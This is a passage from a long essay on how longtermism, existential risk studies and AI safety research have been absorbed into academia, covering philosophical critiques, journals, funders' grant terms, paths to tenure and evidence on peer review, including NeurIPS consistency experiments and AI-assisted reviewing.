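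Christian Tarsney, then at GPI, examined whether anyone can predict effects so far ahead. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, which *Synthese* published in 2023, he allowed for later events that wipe out an action's effects. If such an event has a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the effects last about a thousand years on average, far less than the millions of years in some longtermist calculations. Tarsney found that longtermism still does well for someone who simply maximises expected value. But on some plausible assumptions, its advantage comes mostly from tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, which many people are unwilling to act on.

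David Thorstad, another GPI philosopher, made a more surprising objection in *High Risk, Low Reward* (*Philosophy & Public Affairs*, 2023). Longtermists often argue that preventing extinction is enormously valuable because extinction is likely. Thorstad replied that if extinction is likely, preventing it is less valuable.

A simple model explains why. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the risk of extinction in every century is r. If people survive this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is:

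v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r

Now suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk. It raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its value is:

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

The risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%. Removing it completely is worth one century, which is a great deal but not astronomical. When the risk is high, humanity will probably die out soon anyway, so surviving this century is worth less.

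Longtermists can avoid this result if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century but only 0.01% in each later one. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000 centuries, and halving this century's risk is worth 1,000. The main disagreement is over whether the risk is likely to fall like this, and Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting it are weak. A constant value per century is also a strong assumption, since a growing population would make later centuries worth more. Thorstad considers some such cases, and in a 2024 paper in *Ethics* he criticised other common calculations, for example for ignoring the risks that remain after a project succeeds.

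Others questioned the ethics rather than the arithmetic. Emma Curran argued in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in 2025 that longtermism conflicts with the view that many tiny claims can't together outweigh a few serious ones. A project against extinction may improve each future person's prospects by only a tiny amount, while a malaria charity gives some children a large benefit. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley instead argued that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they count only the interests of people alive now, an argument that makes longtermism less important for policy.

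The original paper finally appeared in 2025 in *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press book that Thorstad, one of the argument's leading critics, edited with Greaves and Jacob Barrett. His objections made the subject easier to study in universities. A doctoral student can now write a chapter on Thorstad's model, and an editor who receives it as an article can find philosophers on both sides to review it.

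Many of the best-known replies still came from people at GPI. This was partly a strength, because GPI hired critics and let them publish, but it makes it hard to tell how widely philosophers elsewhere took up the question. GPI's list doesn't show this, because it covers only GPI's staff, affiliates and working-paper contributors.

### Existential risk studies

Strong longtermism is recognisably a philosophical thesis, but existential risk studies does not fit naturally within one discipline, since a single project may need a volcanologist, an economist and a specialist in food systems. Existential risk researchers have mostly built research centres and held their own meetings.

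FHI helped to bring researchers together with a conference on global catastrophic risks and a book of essays, both in 2008. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the programmer Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh was its first executive director, and Sandberg describes FHI and CSER as siblings. From 2016 CSER held the Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk about every two years, which gave researchers from different disciplines a regular meeting.

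The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, instead used an existing society. It organised sessions at the annual meetings of the Society for Risk Analysis, whose members study hazards such as floods, chemicals and industrial accidents. A session costs much less than a new conference, and the audience already knows how to estimate rare dangers. Speakers also appear in the programme of a professional society, where funders such as the US National Science Foundation look for reviewers.

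The field's papers are scattered across many journals. Researchers at FHI alone published in these:

| Journal | Example |
|---|---|
| *Risk Analysis* | How the fact that observers exist can distort estimates of past catastrophes (2010) |
| *Global Policy* | Bostrom's case for making existential risk a global priority (2013) |
| *Scientific Reports* | An upper limit on the natural rate of human extinction (2019) |

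*Futures*, an interdisciplinary journal about the long term, has also published a lot of longtermist research. Spreading the research across journals brings in readers from several disciplines, but it makes the literature hard to follow, and hiring committees may not know the journals.

Gorm Shackelford and colleagues tried to solve the first problem in *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning*, which *Futures* published in 2020. They created a bibliography that they could keep updating. Volunteers read titles and abstracts and marked which papers were relevant to existential risk. A machine learning program used their decisions to predict which new papers were relevant. In the first ten months, 51 people screened 10,001 abstracts.

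The Kennedy Institute's bibliography had done a similar job for bioethics. Anyone compiling such a list also has to define the field. A study of crop failure may be essential to research on nuclear winter even if its authors have never heard of existential risk, and two volunteers may reasonably disagree about whether to include it. Some researchers objected to the field's direction as well as its boundaries. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, for example, criticised its reliance on a narrow set of assumptions.

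### A journal inside philosophy

The journal *Philosophy of AI* and the Society for the Philosophy of AI began at a conference in Erlangen, Germany. One of the founders, Vincent Müller, had earlier organised AI conferences at FHI. His co-editor, Guido Löhr, wrote in the first volume that existing journals covered either more than AI or more than philosophy, and that the new one would give the subject "a clear disciplinary home".

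The journal charges neither authors nor readers, the society has no membership fee, and reviewing is double-blind. The journal acknowledges support from the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation and a German publicly funded library service, so it doesn't depend on the donors who pay for most longtermist research. Löhr, who as a founder has a reason to be enthusiastic, also reports new professorships, research centres and degree programmes in the philosophy of AI. Longtermism has lacked such permanent posts in philosophy departments.

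The first volume opened with a debate about human extinction from AI. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne split the usual argument into two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and it will then wipe out humanity. They call each way a premise could fail a "survival story". For instance, people might ban dangerous research, or powerful systems might turn out to have harmless goals. Four commentaries followed, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied. The whole peer-reviewed exchange could therefore be cited after one volume, whereas the replies to Greaves and MacAskill took years to appear.

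Most of the 12 papers listed in the second volume of Philosophy of AI (2026) are about minds, language or human dignity, and none has extinction in its title, so the journal is not a general outlet for longtermist research. But Bradford Saad's *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, a GPI working paper in 2024, appears in that volume, a year after GPI closed.

### What outlasted the institutes

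Journal articles have survived the closures best because publishers and libraries keep them available after an institute closes. Technical reports are easier to lose. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) lost the ability to update its website in 2022, and its former members later had to build an archive. FHI's *Archived Papers* includes reports that were unavailable elsewhere or very hard to find, so citations to them could have led to dead links.

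Most of FHI's staff went on to work outside philosophy departments. Its AI governance team left Oxford in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. According to Ough, Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School, Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, and others went to AI companies, think tanks and government. MacAskill, formerly of GPI, is now at Forethought Research, a non-profit outside the universities, as Mounk notes in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*.

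More of GPI's network stayed in universities. Its former assistant director, Andreas Mogensen, now leads the Global Priorities Research Group at the London School of Economics (LSE) and has organised a workshop there for 16 and 17 December 2026. The PhilEvents page for the *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research* lists eight speakers from eight universities, including Greaves at Oxford and Tarsney at Toronto. Six of them appear as authors in GPI's list of publications, but only Greaves and Tarsney are listed there as GPI staff. The PhilEvents page gives the speakers' universities but not their contracts, so it is weak evidence about permanent posts.

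Teaching has grown less than research. Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards taught a course for first-year students at Stanford called "Preventing Human Extinction", and philosophy lecturers can put a paper by Greaves or Thorstad on an ethics syllabus. But these courses are optional and depend on the teacher's interests. Bioethics had compulsory courses in most American medical schools within about two decades, which created jobs.

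The new LSE group is hiring two postdoctoral researchers for four years each. LSE's job listing, *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)*, lists a doctorate in philosophy or another relevant discipline and the ability to publish in top journals as criteria, much as GPI might have. The researchers must spend at least half their time on the group's agenda and can use the rest to build a record in other parts of philosophy. They may need that record when their contracts end, which will be in 2031 if they start in September 2027 as planned.

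## Do research grants lead to permanent academic posts?

The two researchers LSE is hiring will need another job after four years. The main grant programmes in AI safety last no longer than that, and most are shorter. They usually pay for a professor's students and computing, or for researchers on temporary contracts, and the university has no duty to keep anyone when the money runs out. Grants can still help people win permanent posts, but mostly those already on the way to tenure.

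### What universities want from a grant

A grant pays for direct costs, such as the salaries of people working on the project, and usually for some indirect costs, or overheads. Overheads are costs that many projects share, such as buildings and accountants. American research universities negotiate an overhead rate for federal grants, often above 50%. Foundations tend to pay much less. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities to 10% of direct costs, as does Schmidt Sciences, a non-profit founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Neither limit is unusually low. According to a list from Carnegie Mellon University, the Ford Foundation pays 20%, the Gates Foundation 10% and some smaller foundations nothing.

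Suppose a project has $500,000 of direct costs. A federal grant with a 50% overhead rate pays the university another $250,000, while a Coefficient Giving grant pays at most $50,000. Overhead, such as heating the laboratory, costs the same under either grant. A dean may therefore prefer the professor with the federal grant, even if both professors have the same amount to spend on research.

Promotion committees also care about who chose the winners. NSF relies on outside reviewers, including for the programme described in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), so an award is evidence that specialists with no stake in the candidate's career liked the plan. A private funder can decide however it likes. When Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made a large grant to GPI in 2020, it based the amount on the combined judgments of its own Committee for Effective Altruism Support. Those judgments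 may have been good, but a philosophy faculty would have little reason to treat them as an independent opinion of the research.

Universities announce both kinds of grant. The University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory published two articles about its first awards from the NSF programme, including Mallon (2023), *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*. The University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab announced $300,000 from Schmidt Sciences in *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). These announcements are weak evidence about promotion, because press offices announce nearly everything. Grants also matter less in philosophy, where a professor can write an excellent paper without one.

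### Four funders and their terms

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, which pools money from governments, companies and philanthropists. The institute published the project's terms in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The table compares them with the other main funders' terms.

| Programme | Size of a grant | Length | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
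| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Up to $1.5 million | Up to four years | NSF, with outside reviewers |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | Usually 6 to 24 months | An assessment panel and a selection board |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 call | Up to $1 million, or from $1 million to over $5 million | One to three years | Staff and outside reviewers |
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 grant to GPI | £2.4 million | Four years | The funder itself |

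The NSF programme was a clever way to give philanthropic money academic standing. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million contribution. NSF ran the peer review and chose the winners. The philanthropists could watch the process and read anonymised reviews, but their employees could not take part in any proposal. The call set no special limit on overheads, so winners got NSF grants on normal terms, even though some of the money came from a foundation that usually pays 10% for overheads.

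In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, all led by universities. The philanthropists gave up control over the subject matter in return. Several projects were about robots or self-driving cars, one was about power grids, and only Harvard's project description mentions the long-term safety of generative AI. NSF had also ruled out research on defending systems against attackers. The programme's last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call.

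The Alignment Project is closer to what forum authors mean by alignment. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60 (about 7%), according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Each shortlisted team spent four weeks improving its proposal with a research sponsor from the institute. The sponsor did not sit on the panel that assessed the proposal, which should make the panel's approval more convincing to outsiders.

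The February 2026 announcement doesn't say how many of the 60 awards went to universities. Of the three projects it describes, one belongs to the non-profit LawZero, one is led by economists at Yale and MIT, and one by two researchers at Stanford. The programme has brought in established professors from outside AI safety, who already have permanent jobs. It also funds researchers' time, with one award fully supporting five researchers for two years, according to the ELLIS Institute (2026), a German AI research centre.

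Ministers said in February that a second round of grants would follow, and the UK AI Security Institute expected to open it in the summer. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* page said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A professor who had hoped to fund a doctoral student from the second round would have had to find the money elsewhere.

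Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) lists 27 projects, which works out at about $370,000 each. The winners included Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton. The 2026 call offers far more per project and favours collaborations between several laboratories. For the largest grants, it gives priority to projects that are a main focus for their leaders.

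Schmidt Sciences also runs AI2050, a fellowship for people working on how AI can benefit society, a much wider subject than safety. The 2026 group has six senior and 22 early-career fellows, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Three of the early-career fellows are already on the faculty at Carnegie Mellon (Kohlhaas, 2026, *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows*).

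Coefficient Giving offers the widest range of grants. Its 2025 call for technical AI safety research offered about $40 million across 21 topics, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, and a call for AI governance research closed in January 2026. In 2022 it also recommended about $4.8 million for individuals early in their careers, according to Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*. It was a major funder of GPI for years.

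### What $3.3 million bought at Oxford

Open Philanthropy's first grant to GPI, in February 2018, was for three early-career, non-tenured research fellows, two operations staff and a larger office. In April 2020 it recommended another $3,298,715 for general support. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute* gives the same date and sum. GPI intended to hire more fellows in philosophy and economics, and Open Philanthropy again described the posts as "early-career, non-tenured". About $3.3 million more followed in 2021, and Open Philanthropy later recommended two grants totalling $3.1 million for operating costs. The grants listed here from 2020 onwards total about $9.7 million, but GPI closed in 2025.

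A rough calculation shows why a donor might choose temporary posts. If a research fellow costs $120,000 a year, $3.3 million pays for nine fellows for three years each. To create a permanent post, the university could instead invest the whole sum as an endowment and spend perhaps 4% of it, or $132,000, each year. That would pay for one researcher, but a senior professor would cost more.

Nine people can start a literature much faster than one, and they can disagree with each other, as GPI's philosophers did about longtermism. A donor who thinks the next few years matter most, perhaps because of AI, has another reason to spend quickly. But an endowed professor can supervise doctoral students for decades, sit on hiring committees and keep working after the donor's priorities change. If the terms of the chair specify the subject, the university will also have to look for another specialist when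 the professor retires.

A cheaper option is for a donor to pay someone's salary for the first five years, say, on condition that the university then takes it over. This works only if the university wants the person, and it will also consider who is going to teach its undergraduates. NSF, the Alignment Project and Schmidt Sciences all judge the quality of the research and the team, but none lists a promise of permanent employment among its selection criteria.

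The money spent at GPI did help some careers. Some of its former staff now work at other universities, and their publications from GPI probably helped them get there. But those universities had to provide the jobs, and could do so only when they had a vacancy and preferred a global priorities researcher to the other applicants.

### Who can turn a grant into tenure?

The path from grants to a permanent post is clearest in computing and the sciences. A department hires an assistant professor and pays the salary largely from its own budget. The professor wins grants, which pay for students and equipment. If the papers that follow are good enough, the university grants tenure. A private fellowship at Harvard now supports SueYeon Chung, an assistant professor of physics and applied mathematics who studies alignment by comparing AI systems with networks of neurons. The donor doubled the number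 of fellows after federal funding cuts, according to Harvard Gazette's *Aramont Fellowships give scientists freedom to concentrate on high-risk, high-reward research* (2026). Chung already had her job when she won the fellowship, which should help her do the research Harvard will judge her on.

Small grants can start this process. TRAILS, a research institute on trustworthy AI shared by four American universities, has a $20 million award from NSF and the US standards agency. In August 2026 it gave five teams between $40,000 and $160,000 each so that they could produce early results and then compete for larger grants elsewhere (Ventsias, 2026, *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition*).

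A longtermist philosopher has fewer permanent posts to apply for than an AI safety researcher. Philosophy departments have to cover subjects such as logic and ancient philosophy, and a grant for research on extinction doesn't create a need for another teacher. An AI safety researcher can apply for any post in machine learning and teach the ordinary machine learning course. This difference probably affects who gets a permanent post more than the size of the grants does.

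An American doctorate in computer science often takes five years or more, and a British one three or four. Alignment Project grants can fund a doctoral student during the project, but the UK AI Security Institute does not intend them to cover a full four-year PhD. A supervisor with a two-year grant would need other funding for a student's remaining years, and may instead hire a postdoctoral researcher, for whom two years is long enough. Hiring postdocs instead of students produces more research but leaves fewer people with the doctorate that editors expect of a reviewer.

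The same rules can make it harder to accept a permanent post. If an Alignment Project grant holder moves to another university, the institute ends the funding agreement. A junior researcher offered a good post elsewhere halfway through a project must choose between the project and the job, or ask the new employer to wait. The institute is more flexible about starting dates and lets new professors delay a project while they hire a team.

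AI companies compete for the same people. They can pay an experienced machine learning researcher several times a professor's salary, and they have the largest models and the computers to study them. Universities can offer tenure and more freedom to publish, but tenure takes years to earn, and some researchers doubt they have that long to influence how AI develops. Governments compete too. The UK AI Security Institute has hired over 100 technical staff and says they include senior people from Oxford.

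Funders can narrow the gap between universities and companies more easily in equipment than in pay. Schmidt Sciences offers its grantees computing power, software engineers and credits for using leading models, and the Alignment Project also offers computing power. This support makes university laboratories better places to do experiments. It doesn't help philosophers, who need it less but also get fewer job offers from companies.

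### Do a few funders have too much influence?

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called Open Philanthropy the largest philanthropic funder in the area and counted about $12 million in grants from it for technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Transformer, a news site about AI, disclosed in the article that Open Philanthropy was its main funder, so journalists who report on funding in this small field may depend on the funders they cover.

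Funders shape research mostly through the calls they write. Schmidt Sciences, for example, publishes an agenda with three aims and scores proposals on how well they fit it. The first aim is to explain why training and safety measures still leave leading models with goals that fail in new situations. A researcher who thinks this is the wrong question can apply elsewhere, but there are few other funders, and a junior researcher may change topic instead. Funders in large disciplines also have priorities, but these differ enough for most competent people to find a sponsor.

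The number of donors is growing, but many of them support the same programmes. Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund both contribute to the Alignment Project, and the fund also paid for the Alignment Journal's first year. According to Schmidt Sciences, its grantee Kolter joined the Alignment Project's advisory board. Yoshua Bengio also joined, and his organisation LawZero then won one of the 60 grants. This is no evidence of favouritism, since the board guides strategy, a separate panel assessed the applications, and the institute had rules on conflicts of interest. Bengio is also among the most cited computer scientists in the world and would be a strong candidate anywhere. But a sceptical professor who looks up the names will still notice the overlap.

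Company money raises a different worry, that the company could influence which projects are chosen. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI said its money would not influence selection. However, the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* says that each funder may review and score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI joined only when the institute announced the first winners, so a later round would be a better test of the promise.

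Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that new fields have often depended on a few patrons. The Rockefellers and the Kennedys funded bioethics, and the Olin Foundation funded law and economics. These precedents are a good answer to the charge that concentrated funding discredits the research. They are less reassuring about jobs, because those fields became secure when medical schools and law schools began paying for the teaching posts themselves.

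AI safety has started to make that change, since computing departments already employ many of its grant recipients. If every funder named here withdrew, those professors would lose students and computing time but keep their posts. Global priorities research is far less protected from such a withdrawal, and a funder can change its plans quickly. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving began to wind down its Forecasting Fund while it was still evaluating proposals to use AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. In its *Request for Proposals*, it told applicants to expect fewer grants than it had originally announced.

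## Does academic peer review make this research better?

Peer review can help a researcher win a grant or a permanent post, but effective altruists disagree about whether it also improves the research. Experiments at machine learning conferences suggest that reviewers are fairly good at spotting weak papers, poor at choosing between good ones, and likely to miss mistakes in the details.

### The case for outside criticism

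In 2020 Carla Zoe Cremer wrote on the EA Forum about "value-alignment", the movement's term for sharing its aims and outlook. She accepted that people who agree work faster, because they don't have to keep debating their methods. But she argued that nobody is sure what doing the most good involves, so the movement will make mistakes and needs ways to notice them. In a group that agrees, few people will find an outside criticism plausible enough to investigate.

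Cremer worried most about assumptions that effective altruists don't know they hold, since nobody thinks to question them. She thought effective altruists made these assumptions harder to challenge by trusting investigations by non-experts in the movement, rarely publishing in peer-reviewed journals, and deferring to leaders they considered exceptionally intelligent. A member puzzled by a leader's decision might keep quiet for fear of looking slow.

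Some survey data supported her claim that members think alike. In 2019, 81% of effective altruists surveyed favoured consequentialism, the view that only an action's consequences make it right or wrong, compared with 23% of philosophers in another survey. But a movement devoted to doing the most good will naturally attract consequentialists, and Cremer acknowledged that they might be right. She also admitted that she didn't know how much damage the agreement was doing. A later forum post, *What actually is “value-alignment”?*, made the stronger accusation that people who call someone value-aligned usually mean that the person accepts a particular package of views.

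### How the field received *Democratising Risk*

In late 2021 Cremer and Luke Kemp released *Democratising Risk*, a paper that criticised existential risk studies for lacking a rigorous and safe method. They said a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the field and argued for more diverse and democratic ways of studying these risks.

Cremer described the paper's reception in another forum post. She and Kemp had shown drafts to more than 20 reviewers, choosing about half of them because they were likely to be sceptical, and the published version was the 28th. Many effective altruists engaged carefully and improved the arguments. Others tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Cremer and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. They didn't know whether the fears about funding were justified. William MacAskill replied that he would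 be excited to fund in-depth criticism of effective altruism and longtermism.

This is one side's account, and some reviewers may have had good reasons for disliking the paper. But it had 20 reviewers, more than most journals would use, so it didn't lack feedback. Cremer complained that reviewers demanded far more evidence from her and Kemp than from authors whose ideas were popular in the field, even though some of those ideas had almost no peer-reviewed research behind them. An editor from another field might have applied a more even standard, and wouldn't have risked losing a grant.

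### The reply from the forum

The grant applicant whose bibliography was half blog posts was replying to a commenter on Cremer's 2020 post who had more doubts about universities. The commenter agreed with Cremer about non-expert investigations and deference to leaders, but thought academics didn't care about the same things as the movement. Reviewers who don't care about the far future may call a paper on it useless, and rewriting it for them may make it harder to follow for the people who would use it. The commenter hoped the movement would eventually create a branch of academia that shared its concerns, but still thought peer review was worth the effort in the meantime.

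The commenter's main example was AI safety, where the objection has become weaker. Leading AI conferences published more than a thousand safety papers in 2025, so many potential reviewers now work on the subject. The objection still applies to much longtermist research.

Another participant pointed to work by David Roodman for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to check its assumption that the United States should imprison fewer people. Roodman reanalysed the best studies of imprisonment and crime and found fatal flaws in about half of them. He concluded that a modest cut in imprisonment would probably have no effect on crime. Many journals rejected his paper. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time, thought they did so because it offered no new method or theory. Karnofsky was not neutral, and the editors may have seen other faults. If he was right, though, the journals rejected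 the kind of checking that Cremer wanted more of.

Other people in the discussion had found reviewers useful, and one said that peer review had improved every paper they had submitted. NeurIPS's *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* reports that about half the authors surveyed at the conference said the initial reviews had changed their opinion of their own paper, and over 30% had come to think more highly of it. The proportions were similar for accepted and rejected papers. So authors do take notice of reviews, although a changed opinion doesn't guarantee a better paper.

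### Two committees, one paper

If reviewers can recognise good work, two groups of them should mostly choose the same papers. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence tested this when they chaired NeurIPS in 2014. They split the reviewers randomly into two committees and sent about 10% of the submissions to both. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, returned to the results seven years later. For the 166 papers that completed the process, the decisions were:

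| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, about a quarter. If they had chosen at random, at the conference's usual acceptance rate of 23.5%, they would have disagreed on about 36%. More worryingly, each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted.

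To explain this, Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = f + b + e

Here f is the part of the paper's score that all its reviewers share, b is how generous the reviewer is in general, and e is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The organisers could correct for b by comparing reviewers' scores across papers. In the rest of the score, f had a variance (a measure of spread) of 1.28 and e had 1.27, so personal opinion mattered about as much as the reviewers' shared judgement. In a simulation with three such reviewers per paper, a second committee would accept only about 62% of the papers that the first accepted. Adding reviewers helped, but each extra one helped less.

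The organisers of NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of them, and that about half of the accepted papers would again have changed if the conference had rerun its reviewing. The conference had grown about fivefold since 2014, so growth alone doesn't seem to have made its decisions more random. Accepting a smaller share of papers would have made them more random, because more of the decisions would have been about papers that reviewers struggle to tell apart.

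Cortes and Lawrence also compared reviewers' scores for the 2014 papers with later citations. Among accepted papers, they found no significant correlation. This is partly to be expected, since these papers all had fairly high scores and small differences between them may mean little. Among rejected papers, the correlation was weak but real (0.22). One rejected paper was cited more than all but two of the accepted ones.

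### Correctness, importance and reputation

Reviewers have to judge at least two things, whether the paper is right and whether it matters. The decision then affects the author's reputation. Peer review does some of these jobs much better than others.

Reviewers miss many mistakes. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, mention an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the researchers had inserted. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a purpose-built AI checker to find possible mistakes in papers from leading AI conferences and journals. Human experts examined 316 of these, in formulas, calculations, figures and tables, and confirmed 263. All of the confirmed mistakes had got past reviewers, although many probably didn't affect a paper's conclusions. Philosophy journals have the same problem.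 Yew-Kwang Ng's mistaken argument about suffering in nature passed peer review and stood uncorrected for 24 years.

Publication gives critics a fixed text to attack, but they also need somewhere to publish their criticism. *Position* (2025) proposes that machine learning conferences create a track for refutations and critiques, because the conferences have no official way to correct papers they have accepted. Its examples include well-known work on artificial networks that seemed to develop brain-like patterns on their own. Critics later showed that the researchers had built the patterns in without making this obvious. Forums are better for criticism in one respect, since anyone can post an objection under the original text the same day.

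Importance is harder to judge, and reviewers' personal opinions probably affect it more. A reviewer who rejects longtermism can follow every step of a paper on human extinction and still give it a low score. With a single overall score, the editor can't tell whether the reviewer found a mistake or doesn't care about the topic. Cortes and Lawrence suggest separate scores for clarity, rigour, significance and originality, which the organisers would combine by an agreed rule. Separate scores would answer much of the forum commenter's objection, because a reviewer who thinks the question is pointless could still score the paper highly for rigour.

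One acceptance is weak evidence about a researcher. Cortes and Lawrence found later versions of 680 papers that NeurIPS had rejected in 2014, and 427 of them had appeared at other venues, including 72 at AAAI. If a decent paper has a 50% chance at each of three similar venues, its chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.5³, or 88%, so acceptance depends heavily on whether the author can keep resubmitting. Luck averages out over a long career, but a young researcher with two or three papers could easily look much better or worse than she is. Cortes and Lawrence therefore advise employers to give less weight to counts of papers at top conferences.

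### Can AI catch what reviewers miss?

AI is already good at some of the checking that people do badly. After AAAI-26, Biswas and colleagues had a language model insert 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference, then ran their reviewing system on those papers. The system caught 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a model given only a single instruction to review the paper. It did best on correctness errors (76%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45%). In written comments on the real AI reviews, authors and committee members most often complained of poor judgement about novelty, significance and impact.

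In a newer test, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93, so a journal could catch more by using several. Litvak didn't count false alarms, however, so an editor might have to check many complaints that turn out to be wrong. For all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had removed information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. An assumption that a whole field shares is often missing from the text too, so it may be hard for AI to spot, although Litvak didn't test this.

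Letting human reviewers use AI seems to change less. At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues randomly selected 1,686 papers whose authors were willing to let reviewers use AI, and banned the reviewers of those papers from using it. Some reviewers of the other 15,191 such papers were also banned from using AI, but the rest could use it to understand the paper and polish their writing, though not to judge the work. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers in the first group and 26.5% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average scores were also almost identical. Reviews in the second group were about 7% longer, and senior reviewers rated them slightly higher, perhaps partly because of their length.

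This is weak evidence of how well AI could judge papers, because no reviewer was allowed to use it for that. Many reviewers also broke the rules. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers banned from using AI admitted to using it, and 36.5% of the others admitted to at least one forbidden use. The trial also measured only whether decisions changed, not whether they were right.

### The cost of waiting

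ICML 2026 took about three months to review papers, from the full-paper deadline on 28 January to decisions on 30 April. NeurIPS took about four months in 2021. But 73% of the ICML submissions were rejected or withdrawn, and many of their authors will have started again at another venue.

Journals in economics and philosophy are slower. Leading economics journals commonly take two years from first submission to publication, partly because referees ask for extensive revisions. A philosopher may wait several months for a first decision and then have to try another journal. Bradford Saad's paper on AI consciousness took about two years to go from working paper to journal, and *The Case for Strong Longtermism* took six years to appear in a book.

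Leading AI companies now release new models every few months, so a test of whether a particular model deceives its users may be published when hardly anyone still uses that model. If some ability of AI systems doubles every four months, it will be about 1.7 times as high after a three-month conference review and 64 times as high after two years at a journal. Advice on a bill is also worth little after the vote. Research on AI reviewing dates quickly too. Biswas and colleagues' system reviewed conference papers in autumn 2025, and much stronger models have come out since.

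A theorem or an argument in population ethics loses very little value when peer review delays its publication. David Thorstad's objection to longtermism doesn't depend on which AI model is newest. Studies of training methods lose more, but they can stay useful because a method may still work on later systems.

Authors can avoid some of the delay by posting a preprint, so slow review mainly postpones academic credit and independent checking. Late checking can be serious because funders and officials may act on a preprint in its first few weeks, before any reviewer has looked at it. For urgent work, having two specialists spend a few days on the main claims could be more useful than a thorough review a year later.

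### Insiders and outsiders

A dedicated pool of alignment or longtermist reviewers would probably catch more technical mistakes than philosophers or computer scientists in general, but it would be worse at questioning beliefs its members share. Li's study of medical grants similarly found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about work in their own area.

An insular pool of reviewers could also look better than it is. Its members might agree so often that they would do very well in a NeurIPS-style experiment, but Cortes and Lawrence warn that consistent decisions can be consistently wrong. They see some value in disagreement, because reviewers who make different mistakes don't reject the same type of paper every time. Critics such as Cremer and Kemp would be most at risk from a pool that always agreed.

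Some invented numbers show why even one outsider can help. Suppose a specialist has a 50% chance of catching a technical mistake and an outsider has 20%. For a doubtful assumption that most specialists share, the chances are 5% for a specialist and 40% for an outsider. With three reviewers who work independently, the chance that at least one notices the problem is:

| Reviewers | Technical mistake | Shared assumption |
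|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 88% | 14% |
| Two specialists and one outsider | 80% | 46% |
| One specialist and two outsiders | 68% | 66% |
| Three outsiders | 49% | 78% |

Replacing the first specialist lowers the chance of catching technical mistakes by about 8 percentage points and raises the chance of catching faulty shared assumptions by about 32. Replacing the second lowers the former by 12 points and raises the latter by 20, which is a worse trade but perhaps still a good one for a philosophical paper with little mathematics. The 14% chance that three specialists catch a faulty shared assumption is probably too high, because specialists who learned from the same teachers and forum posts don't work independently. If all three always missed the same things, it would be 5%.

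A panel of two specialists and one outsider therefore looks like a sensible default, and the Alignment Journal already plans to recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines. The outsider should know enough to follow the argument. For a paper on the size of future populations, that could be a demographer with no interest in longtermism. The editor could ask her to list the assumptions the conclusion depends on and say which ones she doubts. She could score the importance of the topic separately, so that she couldn't get a paper rejected merely because she dislikes its subject.

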